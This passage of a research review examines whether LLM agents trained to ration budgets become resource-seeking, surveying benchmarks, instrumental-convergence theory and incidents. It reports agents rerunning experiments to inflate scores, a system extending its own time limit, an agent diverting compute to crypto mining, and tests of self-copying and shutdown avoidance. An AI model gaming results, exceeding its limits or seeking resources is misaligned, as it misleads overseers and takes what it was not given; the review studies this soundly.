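$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if late,} \\ r_f & \text{if on time but wrong,} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t}{T_{\max}}\right) & \text{if on time and right,} \end{cases}$$

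where $t$ is the time taken, $T_{\max}$ is the limit, $r_f$ is a fixed reward for a well-formatted answer on time, $r$ is the reward for accuracy and $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for using the time available.

A late answer scores zero, as under Lamb and colleagues' Gate reward, but the bonus for a correct answer grows with the time used. A correct answer halfway to the limit gets 71% of the full bonus, and one at 90% gets 99%. The trainer also scaled the model's writing time to imitate faster and slower machines, which should discourage the model from estimating time from its token count.

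The researchers then gave each model 75% of the time a problem had taken without a limit. The table shows how often each model finished in time on AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (mathematics problems).

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO with no time limit | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
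| Imitation, then GRPO with the time-limit reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

The third row bears directly on whether rewarding outcomes is enough. Training on correctness alone didn't improve the model's timekeeping and seems to have undone much of what imitation had taught. But the tests are small, apparently 30 questions for AIME and 50 for each of the others, judging by the percentages. If so, the four versions finished 51, 66, 57 and 70 of 130 answers on time, and only the difference between the first and the last is more than two standard errors. Most of the improvement probably came from imitation, and the additional gain from reinforcement learning could be noise.

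The fully trained model wrote longer reasoning when it had more time, while the original Qwen models changed little, which is better evidence of rationing. The results on agent tasks are harder to interpret. The trained model did far better than the original at the adventure games, but the four test games were among the 16 used for training. It scored 93.9% on a leaf-classification task, up from 32.0%, but the data-science examples may have taught it more about writing data-science programs than about managing time. Extra time made little difference on the machine-learning tasks because the first few versions of the code usually determined the result.

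### Buying tools under a hard limit

Money is easier to count than time, but tools differ in price, and an agent doesn't know in advance whether a call will return what it needs. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* tests how agents handle this on 765 tasks. The agent has 50 units to spend on 20 tools with random prices between 5 and 50 units, so its budget covers ten calls at the lowest price or one at the highest.

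Agents still managed their budgets poorly when they were told the prices and what they had spent. GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of tasks, often by retrying failed calls. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, overspent on only 12.4%, but it did so by being too cautious, and it solved just 59.1% of the tasks that were solvable within the budget.

The paper's remedy, INTENT, leaves the agent unchanged and checks each purchase before it happens, such as a proposed 10-unit call when the agent has 50 units left.

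1. The harness simulates the rest of the run, with a small model inventing the tool results and every call giving the agent what it wanted. This reveals the agent's plan, which here is the 10-unit call followed by one that costs 20.
2. Another small model estimates the chance that each call will really succeed, say 0.5 and 0.8.
3. The harness divides each price by its chance of success, because an agent that keeps retrying a call with a one-in-two chance will need two tries on average. The plan should cost $10/0.5 + 20/0.8 = 45$ units.
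4. It multiplies this by a risk setting $\gamma$. If the result is within the remaining 50 units, the call goes ahead.

If the first call had only a 0.25 chance of success, the estimate would be 65 units. With $\gamma = 1$, the harness would block the call and show the agent the simulated plan with its probabilities, so it could look for another way. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the estimate would fall to 45.5 and the call would go ahead. The harness also blocks any call that costs more than the agent has left, so the agent cannot overspend.

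| Method | Solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Solved, GPT-5 nano | Tokens used, compared with an agent that isn't told prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% | 0.56 and 0.76 times |
| Search that drops any branch over budget | 44.9% | 57.2% | 1.14 and 1.08 times |
| BATS | 53.0% | 52.8% | 4.13 and 5.76 times |
| One simulated run per purchase | 58.9% | 71.4% | 2.15 and 2.28 times |
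| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% | 1.70 and 2.40 times |

Refusing to overspend accounts for a good part of the gain over prompting, as the second row shows, and looking ahead accounts for the rest. INTENT was also much more robust than prompting when the researchers raised or lowered the prices of useful tools by up to half. However, the budget covers only tool prices, which the researchers made up, and leaves out the cost of INTENT's extra tokens. In Liu and colleagues' search experiments, tokens made up more than 80% of the cost. At those prices, a method that doubles token use to save on tools would cost more than it saved.

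The researchers give three reasons for not training the agent by reinforcement learning. During training, an agent can link what it learns about a tool only to the tool's written description, but the tool's actual quality and reliability change over time. Keeping up would mean retraining a large model often and paying for real tool calls each time. Agents can also phrase a call in countless ways, so it takes a lot of resources to explore the options and work out which calls deserve credit.

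These are good reasons not to train an agent on one fixed market, but weaker reasons not to teach it to read a price list. Lamb and colleagues varied the budget between episodes and got agents that coped with budgets they hadn't seen, and a trainer could vary prices in the same way. The cost of practice isn't decisive either, because the INTENT paper describes other projects that replaced expensive tools with simulated ones during training. Changing tools are also a problem for INTENT, since its small models learn from records of past calls and need periodic updates. The paper doesn't compare INTENT with an agent trained on varied prices, so it's unclear which would work better.

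### Running a business

An agent running a business can earn money as well as spend it. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine. It emails wholesalers to order stock, and a second agent does the physical work of filling the machine, collecting cash and setting prices. Every action moves the simulated clock forward, and the agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a Vending-Bench run lasts roughly two thousand messages and shows agents failing to stay coherent over that length. The sequel, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full year and adds adversarial suppliers.

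*AutoVend* (2026) comes closer to testing rationing. One agent runs 20 sites from a shared warehouse, and anything it does at a site requires a paid visit. This gives it a reason to combine restocking, collecting cash and changing prices in one trip, just as a step budget gave Lamb and colleagues' agents a reason to group their calls.

These benchmarks mainly score the money an agent ends up with, which is a poor measure of how well it rations. An agent can make a lot of money by negotiating well or picking popular products, even if it never considers how much cash it has left. The same agent's results can also vary widely between runs of the Vending-Bench simulations because language models write the suppliers' replies. Running the same business with different amounts of starting cash would measure rationing better. An agent that rations should order smaller quantities and keep more in reserve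 when it starts with less. The warehouse simulation in *BAGEN* tests one part of this skill separately by asking models to forecast cash, time and storage.

### Fixed allowances in research tasks

Agents that do machine-learning research have to divide days of time and thousands of dollars of computing among ideas. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an early sign that they did this badly. It compared two models from 2024 with 61 human experts on seven research tasks. The agents did better under a two-hour limit, but the humans gained more from additional time. *InnovatorBench*, which tested newer models including GPT-5, also found that agents were impatient and managed resources poorly, although they needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results.

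Some agents still leave much of a large allowance unused. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each had $3,000 for model use, according to Buntz's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The researchers' summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that both runs ended with less than half of that budget spent and hours left before the deadline. The agents could monitor their usage, and their instructions encouraged them to spend the money. They had also dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day. With only two runs, the underspending might reflect the harness as much as the models, but it shows that agents can leave a budget unspent even when they can see it and are encouraged to use it.

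*The era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026) describes a similar habit in agents trying to beat a record for training a small model quickly. Claude stopped every nine or ten hours and said it couldn't improve the record.

Other agents keep using their allowance but waste it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. When both struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and let random variation produce better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The transcripts show both models recognized that this would inflate their results.

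The tactic works because an agent that reports its best run can expect a higher score from more runs. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. An agent that wants a high score therefore has reason to use its spare GPU-hours even when it has no ideas left. An outcome reward creates the same pressure in training to use the full allowance. The extra runs are a poor use of computing for anyone who wants a better method. Bakouch's team guarded against the tactic by requiring each new record to pass a statistical test.

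Recent benchmarks measure what agents achieve with different allowances. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Runs lasted up to eight days on eight GPUs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours, and some models found ways to screen ideas with less compute. Bespoke Labs gave agents 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks and found that the ranking of models depended on how much of that time was counted. METR (2026) proposes measuring the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than agents. On a similar task, human labor costs very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement.

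These results measure what agents achieve with a given allowance, but an agent could do well by following the same routine whatever its allowance. The screening that uses less computing is the most promising sign of rationing, because it saves computing for better ideas. To show that an agent is rationing, researchers would need to give the same model 100 GPU-hours and then 3,000, and check whether it screens more strictly with the smaller amount.

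### Where training has reached

The evidence that agents can learn to ration is uneven across resources.

| Resource | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Steps and tokens | Training with budget rewards changed how small models spent them, including under budgets not seen in training |
| Tool calls | Prompts and harnesses helped, but training barely changed how many calls agents made under different budgets |
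| Context space | One training method taught small models to use the remaining space |
| Time | Training helped one small model finish on time, mostly through imitation; some large models pace themselves well, but their developers haven't explained why |
| Money | Prompts helped somewhat and harness controls helped more |
| GPU-hours | Large models with visible allowances left them unspent or wasted them |

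Much of this pattern probably comes from the cost of practice. A trainer can set a step limit for free and can simulate a slow tool by adding a delay to the clock that the agent sees. Spending limits are harder to train with, because the trainer has to pay for real tools or build convincing fakes. Computing allowances are the most expensive. If a GRPO trainer compared eight attempts at a task like Epoch AI's, at 3,000 GPU-hours each, one comparison would take 24,000 GPU-hours. Developers could use much smaller experiments, but an agent that learned to divide ten GPU-hours might not divide 3,000 well, because a larger allowance makes different kinds of experiment possible.

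The large laboratories may already train for some of this without publishing it. Sol and Astra ran in the same harness, but Astra kept to the requested time far more closely. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that this kind of control can come from reinforcement learning that emphasizes instructions about duration, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, it would also help explain Astra's sleeping, because an agent that sleeps through the last half hour earns the same reward for finishing at the requested time.

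## Whether learned rationing is a narrow skill or an instrumental disposition

An agent that learns to ration steps may have learned only that skill, or it may have picked up a general tendency to conserve resources and gather more of them. An agent with that tendency could start taking computing power or money that nobody offered it. Long before language models could use tools, theorists argued that capable agents would use their resources well and try to get more. The evidence supports the first claim much better than the second.

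### Using resources well and getting more of them

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would help it play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the drive to acquire resources gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. A separate drive to use resources efficiently gives it a reason to improve its search algorithm, because the improvement uses resources once and helps in every later game.

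The efficiency drive includes a rule for rationing, the "resource balance principle". An agent should divide its resources so that one more unit would add the same amount to its expected result wherever it was used. In the earlier two-part task, the best split of the 12 tool calls is 4 on the first part and 8 on the second. One more call would then raise the chance of success by 2.6 percentage points if used on the first part and 3.1 if used on the second, which is close to balanced. With a split of 2 and 10, the gains would be 11.2 and 1.6 points, so the agent should move calls to the first part.

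An agent can divide its 12 calls optimally without trying to get a thirteenth. But the calculation it uses to divide them also gives the value of a larger allowance. With 6 calls, a seventh would raise the chance of success by 7.4 percentage points. If the agent could get that seventh call by asking, without penalty, it would do better to ask. Whether it asks depends on what actions it has, what penalties they carry, and what its training rewarded.

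Omohundro predicted in a 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, published 2009) that a system whose goals favour modifying itself would treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. By the same reasoning, a step cap or spending limit may not hold back a capable agent that sees it only as an obstacle.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned these ideas into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those intermediate goals help achieve many different final goals. Bostrom's later list of such intermediate goals includes self-preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

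### What the formal models prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into a mathematical model. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state $s_i$. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it holds limit its choices. Some actions also produce resources. The agent follows the feasible plan that leads to the best final state, measured by

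$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

The agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region. Suppose it is indifferent to region $i$, and let $u$ be the best total it can reach without resources from there. If it can extract at least as many resources from the region as the extraction uses, and those resources make possible a plan worth more than $u$, then every optimal plan takes resources from region $i$. If $U_i$ instead varies by at most $\Delta$ across the region's states, the same result holds whenever the new plan is worth more than $u + \Delta$.

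Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it, to get a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with two 0s and is indifferent to one with a 0 and a 1. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one of its own 0s to flip the other, and it ends up with one 1. If it burns both bits in the second region, it can flip both of its own and end up with two. Every optimal plan therefore takes energy from the region the agent doesn't care about.

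This is the clearest support for the claim that agents seek more, but it applies only loosely to a language-model agent with a step limit. In the model, extracting resources takes nothing away from the agent's other plans, whereas a coding agent uses up steps when it looks for more computing power. The score also depends only on the final state of the regions, so the agent gathers energy in order to use it, and any left over at the end is worth nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that their agent is an ideal maximizer, and that the model can't predict when a real, limited agent would start to behave this way.

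Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do without the notion of a resource. They ask how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals, and call this the state's power:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect from state $s$ under $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has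 a power of 2/3.

Suppose an agent can go left to a dead end or right to a fork that leads to two dead ends, and only its final position matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three dead ends. In four of them the best dead end is on the right, so going right is optimal for most of these reward functions. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense, counting the versions of any reward function that rearrange the same rewards among the states.

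"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to keep options open. Policies that maximize long-run average reward also tend to avoid shutdown, because a shut-down agent has only one future. The paper only conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, and only for agents that barely discount the future.

Later papers relax the assumption that the agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many decision procedures that a change of parameters can redirect towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained agents. It predicts that, for most reward functions, learned policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on. That condition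 may not hold, because training could instead produce an agent with habits that happened to earn reward, and those habits needn't lead it to pursue reward in new situations. Developers also choose reward functions deliberately, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so a result about most reward functions may not hold for the ones in use.

Unspent steps keep an agent's options open, because it can reach more outcomes with ten steps left than with two. The theory therefore gives some support to saving budget in the middle of a run. It gives less support to prolonging the run, because an outcome reward arrives only at the end of the episode. This makes it one of the less typical reward functions, where the agent does well by reaching a terminal state.

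### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we should expect a perfectly rational agent, Sia, to do if we know nothing about her desires. A function $D(W)$ measures how well each possible world $W$ would satisfy her. Gallow assumes that $D(W)$ has the same expected value for every world, that its distribution is symmetric around that value, and that its values for different worlds are independent.

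Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either option in a one-off choice between two, such as taking a pile of money or leaving it. With three or more options, some biases appear. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an option with predictable consequences, and in one three-option example the chances are about 38%, 33% and 29%. She also tends to preserve her current desires and to choose whatever leaves her more choices later.

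That last bias can be strong. Suppose Sia can have one of five prizes, a different one on each of five days, and taking a prize ends the game. If nothing distinguishes the prizes in advance, the first day's prize is her favourite one time in five, so she waits four times in five. But this isn't a bias towards staying alive or getting richer. Gallow also describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. With random desires, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices.

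Gallow also disputes Bostrom's inference that if something is useful to have, it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes too much time and would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources first would only delay the delivery.

The even odds in one-off choices are weaker evidence against resource-seeking than they seem, because the agent has no later decision in which to use the money, which is the usual reason for taking it. When money does lead to more choices, Gallow's own result favours taking it, other things being equal. Random desires are also a strange model of a trained agent, and Gallow accepts that training for a task might make a desire to do that task more likely. But the point about what an agent gives up to get resources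 applies directly to budgets. Twenty more steps would be useful to almost any coding agent, yet an agent that is nearly finished shouldn't use three steps trying to get them.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their objection isn't directly about resources.

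Turner et al. and Gallow start from different assumptions, but both find a tendency to keep options open. Neither proves a general tendency to accumulate resources. The case for accumulation rests on models like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, in which more resources always help and are easy to get.

### What the two readings predict

If learned rationing is a narrow skill, it should depend on the cues present in training. An agent trained with a visible step count should ration steps when it sees a count, waste resources whose use was not penalized in training, and ignore a chance to increase its allowance unless the task calls for it. If it is an instrumental disposition, the agent should ration other resources too, do so without being prompted, hold reserves that the task doesn't need, and try to get more resources or resist losing those it has.

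A third possibility between these is that an agent could learn a general budgeting skill, apply it to dollars and minutes as readily as to steps, and still have no tendency to seek more of any of them. Transfer to a new resource would therefore be evidence against a narrow skill, but it would not show an instrumental disposition. Only the last two rows of the table below concern holding or seeking more than the task requires.

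| Test | Narrow skill | Instrumental disposition | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New limits and tasks, same resource | Carries over if the cues are familiar | Carries over | Carried over to new limits, harder tasks and a new benchmark |
| A resource with no price in training | Little thrift | Some thrift | No test in the main experiments of Lamb and colleagues |
| No count on display | Rationing weakens | The agent keeps its own estimate | One context-trained agent did worse without the numbers |
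| A false or misleading limit | Behaviour follows the number shown | Behaviour follows real scarcity, where the agent can detect it | Premature finishing stopped when the model saw a larger window, and largely vanished in a later model |
| Budget that the task no longer needs | No reason to keep it | The agent protects or stores it | Some agents spent up to the deadline and others left budget unused; none is known to have stored it |
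| A chance to get more | Taken only if the task needs it | Taken even when the task doesn't need it | A few incidents, but no measured rates for agents with budget training |

The transfer to new budgets and tasks rules out a set of memorized habits. But it fits both a narrow skill and an instrumental disposition, because the resource and the wording of the budget stayed the same. An easy next experiment would be to give the step-trained agent of Lamb and colleagues a token budget, to test whether its rationing carries over to a different resource.

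Dependence on a displayed number is better evidence for a narrow skill than for an instrumental disposition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish tasks early depended on how much context it was told it had, and Claude Fable 5 showed a milder version mostly when a harness displayed a countdown. The habit also mostly disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, whereas a general drive to protect context should have become stronger as models became more capable, or at least survived a model change. However, Opus 4.5 may simply have had no count to react to.

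None of these agents was clearly saving anything for later. The small search agents that Zhang and colleagues tested kept using actions until the deadline, often against their own estimates. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favored answering at once over searching further, but it answered at only 32 of them. An agent with a general tendency to conserve should have stopped at most of these points, since stopping would have saved searches and, by its own estimates, improved its chances.

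Leftover budget doesn't show an instrumental disposition either. The two research agents that spent less than half of their $3,000 had no later use for the rest, so they look more like agents that quit early than agents building a reserve. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the better-trained agents also reached similar success rates once the budget was generous. If some had been holding back steps they needed, their success rates should have been lower.

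### What a reset rewards

Most training setups also give a reason to expect agents to learn thrift without hoarding, because each episode starts with a new allowance and unused resources don't carry over. Lamb and colleagues draw each episode's budget at random, independently of the task, so nothing an agent does in one episode changes what it gets in the next.

The argument is easiest to see with a value function. Let $V_t(s,b)$ be the highest expected reward an agent can still earn at step $t$, in situation $s$, with $b$ units left. Then

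$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{t+1}(s',\, b-\kappa(a))\bigr], \qquad V_{\text{end}}(s,b) = R(s),$$

where $\kappa(a)$ is the amount that action $a$ uses, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $R(s)$ is the outcome reward. The value of having one more unit is $V_t(s,b) - V_t(s,b-1)$. In the middle of a run, this is positive if the extra unit might help later in the run. At the end it is exactly zero, because $R(s)$ doesn't depend on $b$.

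Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a patch at step 20 of 30 with an 80% chance of being right, and ten more steps of checking would raise that to 90%. An agent that saves those steps lowers its chance of success by ten percentage points and gains nothing. Training therefore discourages saving steps when using them would help. When they wouldn't help, the agent gets the same score whether or not it uses them, both under an outcome reward and under Lamb and colleagues' Gate reward, which gives full credit for solving a task within budget and none otherwise.

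A few reward functions do favor leaving budget unused. Linear-Cost deducts reward for every step from the start, so a solved run that uses half its budget earns 0.75 and one that uses all of it earns 0.5. But the agent gains nothing from still having the unused steps afterwards, so it learns to use fewer steps rather than to accumulate them.

The reset does not, however, discourage agents from seeking a larger budget. In the experiments of Lamb and colleagues, agents cannot enlarge the budget, so training neither rewards nor penalizes attempts to do so. If such attempts could work, the reward would often favour them. Under Gate, a solution at step 14 earns nothing with a budget of 10 and full credit with a budget of 20. Under Linear-Cost, doubling the budget would halve the penalty even on runs that had plenty of steps. So if a training environment accidentally lets agents edit their own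 limits, training could teach them to raise those limits, and they would do so only to help with the current task.

The reset argument is about incentives, which don't fully determine what an agent learns. A model learns from human writing before it acts as an agent, and much of that writing praises saving and keeping reserves. If hoarding neither helps nor hurts the score, training doesn't select against it. An agent could also learn an overly broad rule. In the middle of a run, having more budget left usually goes with better results, so training might teach an agent to favour a large remaining budget in general. That rule would lower its training score only slightly, because it goes wrong only at the end of a run.

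### When something carries over

Money, stored notes and monthly quotas often do survive the end of a task, and then saving can pay. Take the two-part task again, with the agent buying its calls in advance. It has an allowance of 9 calls for each of two such tasks, and success on the second is worth three times as much as success on the first. If unused calls disappear, it should use all 9 each time. It succeeds with probability 0.646 on each task, and the expected total is $0.646 + 3 \times 0.646 = 2.58$. If unused calls carry over, the best plan is to use 5 on the first task and 13 on the second, which gives

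$$0.366 + 3 \times 0.812 = 2.80.$$

The agent does much worse on the first task to do better on the second, so it would look lazy if it were judged on the first task alone.

To teach an agent to save calls for a later task, the training signal has to carry over between tasks along with the unused calls. If the trainer scores the two tasks separately, the first run loses reward for using only 5 calls, and the second run gets the credit for succeeding with 13. Training would then teach the agent to spend everything on the first task, even though unused calls persist. To reward saving, a trainer would have to treat both tasks as one episode with a single score, or pass some of the later reward back to the earlier run. Existing methods already struggle to assign credit within a single run, so assigning it across runs would be harder still.

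The same condition applies to memory. An agent that writes useful notes at the end of one task uses steps to make a later task easier, but if the tasks are scored separately, those steps don't improve the first task's score.

With quotas, the renewal rule matters most. A monthly quota that expires encourages an agent to use up what is left, even on work of little value, while one that rolls over encourages saving. If next month's quota depends on this month's use, as with some office budgets, an agent that plans far enough ahead could gain by using more than it needs, so that its allocation isn't cut. Training across renewals could teach any of these habits, and a developer who saw only one task at a time would have trouble telling them apart.

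Business simulations give an agent in training the most direct reason to accumulate resources, because cash persists through a long episode and the score is mostly the money at the end. But money is then the goal itself, so accumulating it doesn't show an instrumental disposition. A more informative test would move the trained agent to a task where money is available but doesn't affect the score, and check whether it still collects money.

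### Agents that took more than they were given

Most direct evidence of agents seeking resources comes from tests and incidents unrelated to budget training. In 2025, He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, which tests whether a model given a goal turns to behaviour such as copying itself or avoiding shutdown. They reported such behaviour more often in models trained directly by reinforcement learning than in models trained on human feedback. This fits the worry that optimizing for outcomes encourages instrumental behaviour, but the models also differed in other ways, and copying itself is very different from rationing tokens.

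In 2026, Hoscilowicz ran the same benchmark on Qwen3 models and found that the results depended heavily on a short addition to the prompt. A 30-billion-parameter model showed instrumental behaviour on most tasks when the addition encouraged it, and on very few when the addition discouraged it. A deep-seated disposition should be harder to suppress, but the result also means that a careless prompt could bring the behaviour out.

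Masumori and Ikegami tested scarcity more directly in a 2025 simulation. Language-model agents on a grid could collect and share energy, reproduce or attack one another. When energy was scarce, several models attacked other agents to get the energy they needed to survive. Nobody had trained the models on a budget for this test, so the behaviour more likely comes from human stories about survival in their training data, or from their general training, than from learned rationing.

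In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments, had sometimes tried to extend its own time limit when an experiment took too long. More recently, researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent model, had diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during its training without being asked.

Plain task completion explains the AI Scientist's behavior well. Its experiment needed more time, it could change the time limit, and doing so was a quick way to finish. The case also fits Omohundro's prediction that agents would treat barriers as problems to solve, but the system sought only the resource it needed for its assigned work. Also extending limits that weren't about to stop it would have been evidence of a broader disposition.

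ROME is harder to explain, because cryptocurrency doesn't help an agent finish a software task. The agent may have been acquiring a general-purpose resource, or the mining may have been an accident of exploration. During training, agents try a huge number of commands, and a model that has read about cryptocurrency mining may occasionally start doing it. If the run succeeds anyway, an outcome reward reinforces the mining along with the useful work, so mining might even become more common for a while. It would help to know whether mining became more frequent as training continued and whether the agent ever tried to use or keep the proceeds, but a single incident report isn't enough to establish either.

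A controlled test could help distinguish a narrow rationing skill from an instrumental disposition to acquire resources. Researchers could take an agent trained to ration steps under a reward like Gate and give it a command that uses one step and adds ten to its budget. They would offer the command on easy tasks that the agent normally finishes with steps to spare, on hard tasks that it can't finish in time, and after it has completed its work. An agent that has only learned to ration well should use the command on the hard tasks and rarely otherwise. An agent that seeks resources because they are generally useful should also use it on the easy tasks, and perhaps even after finishing.

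The researchers could then repeat the test with tokens or dollars, which the agent never had to ration in training, and with the running count hidden. They could also cut the allowance partway through a run to see whether the agent adjusts its plan or tries to get around the cut. To isolate the effect of budget training, they would need to run an untrained copy of the model and one trained on success alone through the same conditions. If all three models acquired unneeded steps equally often, budget training would not explain the habit.
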